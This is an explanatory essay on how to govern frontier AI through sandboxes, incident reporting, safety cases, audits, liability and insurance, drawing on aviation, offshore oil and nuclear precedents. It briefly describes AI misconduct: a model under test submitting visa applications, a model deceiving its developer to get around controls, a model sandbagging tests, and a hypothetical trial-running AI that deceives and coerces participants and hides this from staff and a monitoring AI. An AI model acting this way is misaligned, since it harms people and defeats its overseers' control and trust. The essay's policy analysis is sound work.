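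The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and injured patients can still seek remedies under laws the state has not waived. The agreement lasts 12 months and is not a state endorsement of the company. It can't waive federal law, so it remains unclear whether Nolla needed FDA permission.

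### Why pilots report their own mistakes

A sandbox covers a few chosen products, whereas a reporting system can collect reports of incidents from a whole industry. The standard example comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

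The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, although it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

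Denmark tested the effect of immunity more directly. In 2001 it passed a law that protected air traffic controllers and other aviation staff who reported their mistakes in confidence. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the system started and 980 in the year after. The increase came from controllers reporting events they would previously have kept quiet about, not from a matching rise in danger.

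The same figures show why a regulator can't treat reports as loss data. The number of reports may rise because there is more danger or because people are more honest about what happened, and nobody knows how many events go unreported. Reports are much better for finding out how things go wrong. One clear account of a misleading chart can be enough to get the chart fixed. But an agency without enough specialists to read the reports can collect thousands and learn very little.

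### What AI developers must report

California and New York have both set reporting duties for frontier developers. The EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models and, separately, high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. This table compares the duties on developers of the most capable models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
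| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For high-risk uses, the EU Act generally allows 15 days to report an incident, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A short deadline helps other companies that may have the same flaw, though the first report will often have to leave out the cause. California's 15 days give a company more time to investigate, but a fast-moving attack could be over by then. None of these deadlines helps if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, as was reportedly the case at first with OpenAI's agents.

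The definitions probably matter more than the deadlines. California's "critical safety incident" mostly covers events in which someone has died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. New York largely follows California. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property, but it also centres on harm that has already happened. The lessons from aviation's system come mainly from near misses, and these laws don't cover most incidents of that kind.

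Outsiders can see very little of what developers have reported so far. California keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries only from 2027, and New York's reporting duty has not started. Most known incidents have become public in other ways. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) includes a State Department spokesman's account of an episode in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Nobody was hurt, so a developer might well conclude that California's law did not require a report. But a near-miss system should collect such episodes, because they show a model acting on the outside world during a test.

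Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that agencies already regulating medicine or consumer products could use incident reports to deal with problems under existing law, and that legislators could use them to identify problems no agency has the power to address. Neither use requires an estimate of how common the incidents are.

### Should reporting earn protection?

The visa incident prompted the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had formed at the end of September. In October the task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

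*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the task force changed course a month later. At a meeting on 12 November, it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. An unnamed official told Eastland that the existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information.

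Experience in aviation supports part of this. A company that expects a fine for every problem it reports has a reason to report fewer. If twelve months of leniency revealed a flaw that several developers shared, the government might prevent far more harm than it could by fining one of them.

But aviation's immunity is much narrower. It protects individual pilots and controllers, while the task force's advice would protect companies that can profit from taking risks. Pilots also have a personal reason not to ignore danger, since they may die in a crash. The FAA excludes accidents and deliberate violations, and the published account of the White House advice mentions no such exclusions. If agencies protected every incident a company reported, a developer could release a model with a known weakness and avoid the penalty by promptly reporting the incident.

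The relief may also produce less information than its supporters hope. Federal agencies can't stop California or New York from imposing fines, and limits on regulatory liability would not by themselves stop injured people from suing. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would still have reason to withhold information. Agencies can also demand some records without offering anything in return, as the FTC did with its subpoenas.

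A better approach would be for agencies to promise not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, while remaining free to act on what they learned from other sources. The promise could exclude deaths, deliberate violations and flaws the company had failed to fix, and the reports could go to a body with no power to punish. Publishing the lessons without company names would also help, since United's warning was no use to TWA's pilots while only United had it.

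The task force is also seeking information from people outside the companies. On 3 December, its chairs and AI company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord between the administration and the industry. Developers are supposed to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

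## The case for making companies show that they manage the risk

When a technology is new, the company developing it usually knows more about its hazards than any regulator. An AI developer, for example, can see how a model behaves during training, months before the public can use it. Many specialists in regulation conclude that the law should make the company find the hazards, control them and justify its choices to someone else. A regulator can write such a rule without data on past losses because the rule lets the company choose its precautions.

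### Rules about equipment, results and management

A food agency that wants to keep dangerous bacteria out of cooked hamburgers could require a certain type of oven (a technology standard) or limit the bacteria in the finished burgers (a performance standard). NHTSA combined these two methods for stability control. Under management-based regulation, the food agency would instead order each factory to work out where contamination could happen, write a plan to prevent it, and keep records showing that staff follow the plan.

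In the 1990s, US agencies made seafood, meat and poultry companies show that they manage food safety risks, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses food safety as one of its case studies to work out when this method suits a problem. Under HACCP, a hamburger factory lists its hazards, such as *E. coli* in raw beef, and the steps at which it can control them, such as cooking. It sets a limit for each step, such as a minimum temperature, checks production against that limit, and decides in advance what to do with a batch that doesn't meet it. Government meat inspectors used to rely mainly on looking at, touching and smelling the meat. They now check the plan and the records too.

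Coglianese and Lazer found that management-based regulation can be effective when companies differ a lot and the results are relatively hard to monitor. The food industry meets both conditions. A rule about ovens doesn't apply to a company that packs raw oysters, and inspectors can't see bacteria with the naked eye. If one burger in 1,000 is contaminated, an inspector who tests 60 will find no contamination about 94 percent of the time.

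AI clearly meets the condition on monitoring, since the catastrophe that worries people most has not happened. The condition on variety is more doubtful, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and they use similar methods. But the models change so quickly that a rule written for this year's models may not suit next year's. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that having few developers helps, because a regulator has time to read each submission properly and the companies can afford to prepare one.

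Leaving the method to the company also lets it use its own knowledge to find cheaper precautions, as Coglianese and Starobin (2020) point out in *Management-Based Regulation*. But people may disagree about what good management is, which Coglianese and Lazer give as one reason this kind of regulation is so complex to run. Microbiologists know what temperature kills *E. coli*, which settles much of the question for hamburgers. AI developers have no equivalent standard, so a company can write a plan and follow it perfectly without knowing whether its precautions are enough.

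### What changed after Piper Alpha

British offshore oil regulation is the usual model for a stricter version, in which the company must also persuade the regulator that it manages the risk. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The fire burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms, and 167 men died.

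At the time, every platform had to follow the same rigid rules, which the government enforced by inspection (Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991)). Roderick Allison, who later ran the offshore safety division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), said that Piper Alpha's managers had never systematically assessed the risk of an explosion breaking the gas pipes. The law had not required them to, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World U.K. safety cases*.

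Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990. The first was that operators be required to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Cullen also wanted a specialist inspectorate within HSE, which took over offshore safety from the energy department. Regulations followed in 1992, and it is now an offence to operate a platform without an accepted safety case.

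The platform's operator or owner writes the case, which has to show that the company has adequate systems for managing safety and will reduce the risk of a major accident to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable". In British law, this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE's acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe", according to *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, its guide for inspectors. Officials use their own expertise to decide whether a case is acceptable. The operator must show that its arrangements are adequate, but does not have to prove it. Inspectors can reject a case if the gaps in the company's hazard identification are so large that its decisions are unreliable, or if further precautions would be reasonably practicable. They don't verify the facts in the document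 at this stage.

Other parts of the system provide the verification. Each operator must have independent specialists examine the equipment that safety depends on, and HSE can act against an operator whose arrangements for this are poor. The operator must also follow its safety case, and HSE treats a deliberately misleading one as a serious offence. A regulator that adopted only the safety case would leave out much of what makes the British system credible.

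### A safety case for an AI model

An AI safety case would have the same basic structure: a claim that the system is safe enough, an argument for the claim, and evidence for the argument. It would also state its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. This table simplifies a safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for a chatbot.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and staff review suspicious activity. The company must write a new case once the model improves beyond a stated allowance. |
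| Claim | The chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year. |
| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tried, because it stays below certain capability limits. |
| Evidence | Experts' reasons for choosing those limits, the company's test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much it could improve after release. |

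Buhl and colleagues do not say that a case like this would be good enough, but it is a useful example because no clean record could support the number in the claim. By the 3/*n* shortcut, that would take 30 million system-years without such an event. The claim therefore has to rest mostly on reasoning. If every route to a disaster includes a step the model can't help with, it doesn't matter how many people try. This argument is strong provided that the experts have thought of every route and the tests show what the model can do, but a model that recognises a test might perform worse on purpose.

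The argument also stops working once a model passes the capability limits. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards are effective or that the model would not use its abilities to cause harm. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most published AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In aviation, they say, engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They want an AI safety case to start before training and continue until the company retires the model. It might record how developers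 changed the training to limit what the model learned about weapons.

This is a fair criticism, but aircraft engineers understand fairly well how a design choice affects the chance that an engine fails, whereas AI developers often find out what a training choice did by testing the result. A case that covered the whole life of a model would still be better than one written at the end, because a company that discovers a problem a week before release has a strong incentive to explain it away.

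### Who writes the standard, who checks and what happens on failure

Governments have so far asked AI developers for less than a full safety case. The usual legal duty is to write a safety framework and follow it. A framework is a company's general plan for all its models, while a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case would also have to justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays within the company's limits is safe enough.

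Europe, Illinois and the White House have adopted quite different versions of the idea.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois, SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Independent experts wrote the Code, and each company writes its own framework under it | Each company | The companies, separately and together |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | An auditor hired by the company, every year from 2028 | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |
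| What happens on failure | Fines under the AI Act, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million | No legal penalty |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that they have done so. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Meta still has to obey the Act. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025).

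These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

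Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed adding another 38 staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The office also has to consider how the US government will react. When the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

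Illinois relies on auditors instead of a large public office. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects its model weights. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

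California and New York also regulate frontier developers but require no such audit (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks in which the industry had a lot of influence (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)). The penalties in Illinois are small, with a first fine of at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue even for the smallest company covered, so the law depends heavily on companies not wanting the public to read a bad audit.

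The White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no fines. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

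The original text had no dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

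In the North Sea, a platform can't start operating until a public official has read and accepted its safety case. None of these arrangements has that requirement. Even the AI Office, which has the strongest formal powers of the three, does not have to approve a model before its release. The US government has sometimes gone further than the accord. In June 2026 it used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, and allowed them back after the company had strengthened their security (Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)).

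### What an auditor can check without a standard

The main objection is that an auditor without an agreed standard can check only paperwork. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In finance, those standards cover how to gather and test evidence, and separate accounting rules determine what counts as profit or debt. AI has nothing comparable to those accounting rules.

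A company might promise in its framework to add extra safeguards if a model helps novices complete 20 percent of the steps in making a pathogen. An auditor can check whether the company ran the test, what the score was and whether it added the safeguards. But the auditor has no agreed basis for saying that the limit should have been 5 percent, or that the test was too easy. Companies also have a reason to promise little if they can be fined for breaking their own promises.

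Engineers call the result "paper safety". One example is the safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

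Checking paperwork can still be useful. The workers on Piper Alpha started the pump because the paperwork about the missing valve had not reached them, and a good audit of the permit system could have exposed the problem. Someone auditing an AI company might similarly find that nobody had the authority to stop a release, or that the company had skipped a test it had promised. The auditor wouldn't need a theory of how dangerous AI is to find these problems.

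Defenders of audits also reply that standards develop from practice. The food company Pillsbury developed the HACCP method with NASA in the 1960s to prevent food poisoning in astronauts, and regulators made it compulsory for American meat about thirty years later. American companies hired auditors for decades before the accounting profession began issuing formal guidance on accounting rules in 1939. Buhl and colleagues expect AI standards to develop in a similar way. A regulator could begin by only collecting safety cases, use them to learn what the best companies do, and later write rules for everyone else.

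The history supports this reply, but it also shows that the process can be slow and that disasters prompted much of the progress. American accounting rules followed the 1929 crash, and the meat rules followed an outbreak from undercooked hamburgers that killed four children. Regulators who want to learn about AI without waiting for disasters have to learn from the audits, so someone outside the companies needs to read them and draw general lessons.

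Illinois's emergency management agency will receive the redacted audits, and from 2029 it must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards, but companies left to themselves will tend to choose standards they already meet. The federal government has its own framework for evaluating models, but it decided in August not to publish it, so independent auditors can't use it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

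SB 315 could also require more of auditors. They must already report whether the company substantially complied, describe any significant departures and recommend ways to improve compliance, but they have no duty to say so if they think the company's limits are far too lax. If they also had to give an opinion on whether the company's tests could have detected the dangers they were meant to detect, those opinions would provide some of the material for writing a real standard.

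## The case for leaving the risk to liability and insurance

Auditors need somebody to write a standard first. People who favour liability think a government could avoid much of the work of writing standards by making companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for the best precautions, and it knows its product better than any regulator. If it buys insurance, the insurer also has money at stake and will want to check those precautions.

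Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applies this argument to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that developers of frontier models create risks that fall mostly on other people, and that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, would make the developers bear those risks. A regulator has to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong, whereas a court can examine a real failure and award compensation for it without knowing how often such failures happen.

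Weil wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The usual alternative is negligence, under which the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts judge reasonable care largely by what the rest of the industry does. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and a company that only has to match its rivals has little reason to find out. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many victims already have health insurance, so strict liability would make customers pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices. His objection matters more for everyday injuries than for catastrophes.

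Insurers can add to the pressure on companies to be careful. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting the information needed to set safety standards. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careful ones less and refuse to cover reckless ones. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal regulator, NHTSA, did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. Cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity at login) a normal precaution (*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Tech Policy Press).

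### When a company expects to pay

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risk than the regulator does, and when running the courts costs less than supervising everyone. Liability works badly when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it caused or would probably escape a lawsuit.

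AI developers know more about their models than regulators do, but liability can't make a company pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million. A $200 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not take it.

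Victims may also struggle to prove what caused the harm. If a terrorist made a pathogen using a downloaded model that a second company had modified, the victims would have to establish which model helped and whether the attack would have failed without it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) adds that the victims, the developer and the company using the model may all be in different countries. Weil accepts that some harm has no legal remedy. If one developer published a model that helped its rivals catch up, and the resulting race led one of them to release something dangerous, nobody could plausibly hold the first developer liable.

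A large enough disaster could produce more claims than courts could handle, even if the company responsible still had money to pay them, and nobody could bring a claim after a disaster that killed everyone.

Shavell's conditions therefore hold fairly well for harms that are common enough to leave a record, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and fail mainly for catastrophes with no historical record.

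### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for a catastrophe before it happens. When a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug badly injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk is worth

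0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000,

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and courts usually also require malice or recklessness. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and thinks state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement.

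In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout doubts that the idea would work even if it were legal. Trout expects that smaller harms that indicate a risk of catastrophe will be hard to find, that courts' estimates of that risk will vary widely, and that companies may decide good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. The variation in estimates is a serious problem, because in Weil's example a jury that chose 0.02 percent would award $200 million and one that chose 2 percent would award $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least has a specific failure to study. This is true, but one failure reveals much more about how a system goes wrong than about how often it would destroy a trillion dollars' worth of property.

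The award also has to reflect the chance that the developer will be sued. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused a smaller harm that led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court would have to multiply the award by ten to correct this.

The proposal depends on near misses that injure somebody, and Weil concedes that it works poorly if a catastrophe would come without warning. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepts that companies might eliminate small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, whereas the White House wants to encourage them to report incidents by offering liability relief.

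### How an insurer sets a price

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer would then face a cost as soon as it released a model, and an insurer more cautious than the developer would have to agree to cover the risk. This depends on insurers being willing to sell the policies.

Besides running costs and profit, a premium covers the claims the insurer expects, with a loading added in case that estimate is too low. It also covers the return investors want on the capital the insurer must hold to survive a bad year.

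Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies that use AI. It wants to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of years, as European insurers must, and its investors want a 10 percent annual return. The table shows the yearly cost per customer in three situations.

| Invented figures, per customer | Known 1% chance, separate accidents | Uncertain chance, separate accidents | Uncertain chance, one shared AI model |
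|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loading for uncertainty | none | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of capital | $9,000 | $15,000 | $970,000 |
| **Premium** | **$109,000** | **$315,000** | **$1,270,000** |
| Premium as a share of cover | 1.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |

If each company has a known 1 percent chance of an accident and the accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never face more than 19, so it needs only $90 million in capital beyond the $100 million it collects to cover expected claims.

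Without a record of losses, the insurer might still guess 1 percent but worry that the true figure is 3 percent. If it charged for 1 percent and was wrong, it would lose about $200 million a year, so it charges for 3 percent, which roughly triples the price.

Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and a fault in it would hit them all in the same year. The expected claims are the same, but the insurer will owe either nothing or $10 billion. It needs $9.7 billion in capital on top of its premiums, and that capital accounts for most of the price. Most companies would go without insurance, because each would have to pay $1.27 million a year when the insurer's best guess of its expected loss is $100,000 a year.

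This exaggerates the cost somewhat, because a large insurer can use the same capital to back policies on hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as the fault. The survival rule also has a flaw. If the insurer thought the shared fault had only a 0.4 percent chance of happening, the rule would not require it to hold any capital for the fault. Its policies would be much cheaper, but it could go bankrupt when its customers needed it.

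Judging by real prices, the example seems about right. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of the maximum payout. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover catastrophic AI risks, or to charge more than 10 percent and add many exclusions.

Shared faults worry insurers even when nobody expects a catastrophe. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line. The camera could pass a whole run of defective products before anyone noticed, so a single fault could lead to thousands of identical claims.

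### What insurers are doing about AI

Most business insurance was written before generative AI and doesn't mention it, so it may cover losses that the insurer never priced. The industry calls this "silent AI". In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published forms to remove some of that cover. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to add three of these forms to commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property, and also cover "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation.

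| ISO form | What it excludes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work |

Under the broadest form, an insurer might refuse a builder's whole claim if the builder used AI for one cost estimate and that estimate contributed to an accident.

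Insurers generally have to file a form with a state before using it there. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

A record in force means that an insurer may use the exclusion in that state. It doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies, and one insurer filing in 40 states can create 40 records. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley had all filed by April, according to Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The figure behind that title is a count of filing records, not policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed, but some have not started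 using the exclusions (Phillips (2026), *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*). Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them when Jergler (2026) asked him for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of businesses, dislike the broad exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh's Nick Studer added that in many losses nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes. Studer's point is stronger, because few claims over a short period are weak evidence about a fault that could affect every customer at once. Lam defends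 the exclusions on the grounds that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover some businesses at all.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. An insurer can price this kind of policy because it can test the chatbot first and limit the payout. But Rosanes reported in August that no product from a state-licensed insurer replaced the cover that the exclusions remove.

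CSIS describes the insurance industry as regulating AI "by withdrawal". A business whose policy excludes AI has to pay for its own mistakes, which puts some pressure on it. But the exclusion gives no guidance on which precautions to take, and the victims may get nothing if the business is small. Exclusions also apply mostly to companies that use AI, while the largest risks may depend more on how developers train their models.

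### How governments kept insurers in the market

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s because they couldn't get enough insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required them to buy as much coverage as private insurers would sell and promised public money for claims above that amount. Later amendments replaced most of the public money with payments from the industry.

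Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer the cover and the government shares the largest losses.

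| | Nuclear accident | Terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Private insurers, up to about $500 million | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance covered |
| Who pays next | All reactor operators together, up to about $13 billion | The government pays 80% of the rest and the insurer 20% |
| Above that | Operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to help | Neither has to pay once the total reaches $100 billion in a year |

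The nuclear amounts come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Nuclear operators pay their share only after an accident, even one at somebody else's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. For terrorism, the government pays only if the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in a year. An insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover some of its money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

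Both laws succeeded in keeping insurance available. Whether the insurers made anyone safer is harder to establish.

The evidence is strongest for nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the safety assessments of the federal regulator and of an industry body. Trout also cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer. But some of the difference may have been an extra charge for uncertainty rather than a better forecast. And although the ratings show that insurers can recognise safer plants, they don't show that insurers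 made them safer, because federal inspectors were supervising the same plants.

A study of underground fuel tanks gives better evidence that pricing can change behaviour. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that costly leaks fell by more than 20 percent when an American state closed its public clean-up fund and owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. But tanks leak often enough to show which ones are dangerous, and insurers have little such data on emerging risks.

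There is little evidence that insurance has prevented terrorist attacks. Insurers now model the risk, partly using hypothetical attacks that the government requires them to price, but an attacker can choose a less protected target. A free federal guarantee also does not reward a building owner for better security. The nuclear scheme originally had a similar problem. The government based its fee on a plant's maximum power output, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one.

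### Copying these schemes for AI

The most detailed proposal comes from Trout, who works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance company owned by the developer itself, because it would be unlikely to challenge its owner.

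Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million, and therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers didn't, the government would threaten to make existing insurers create a joint pool. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that helps them all. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. The largest developers could afford that, but it would take 40 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $500 million a year, so Trout suggests the requirement could grow with a company's activity.

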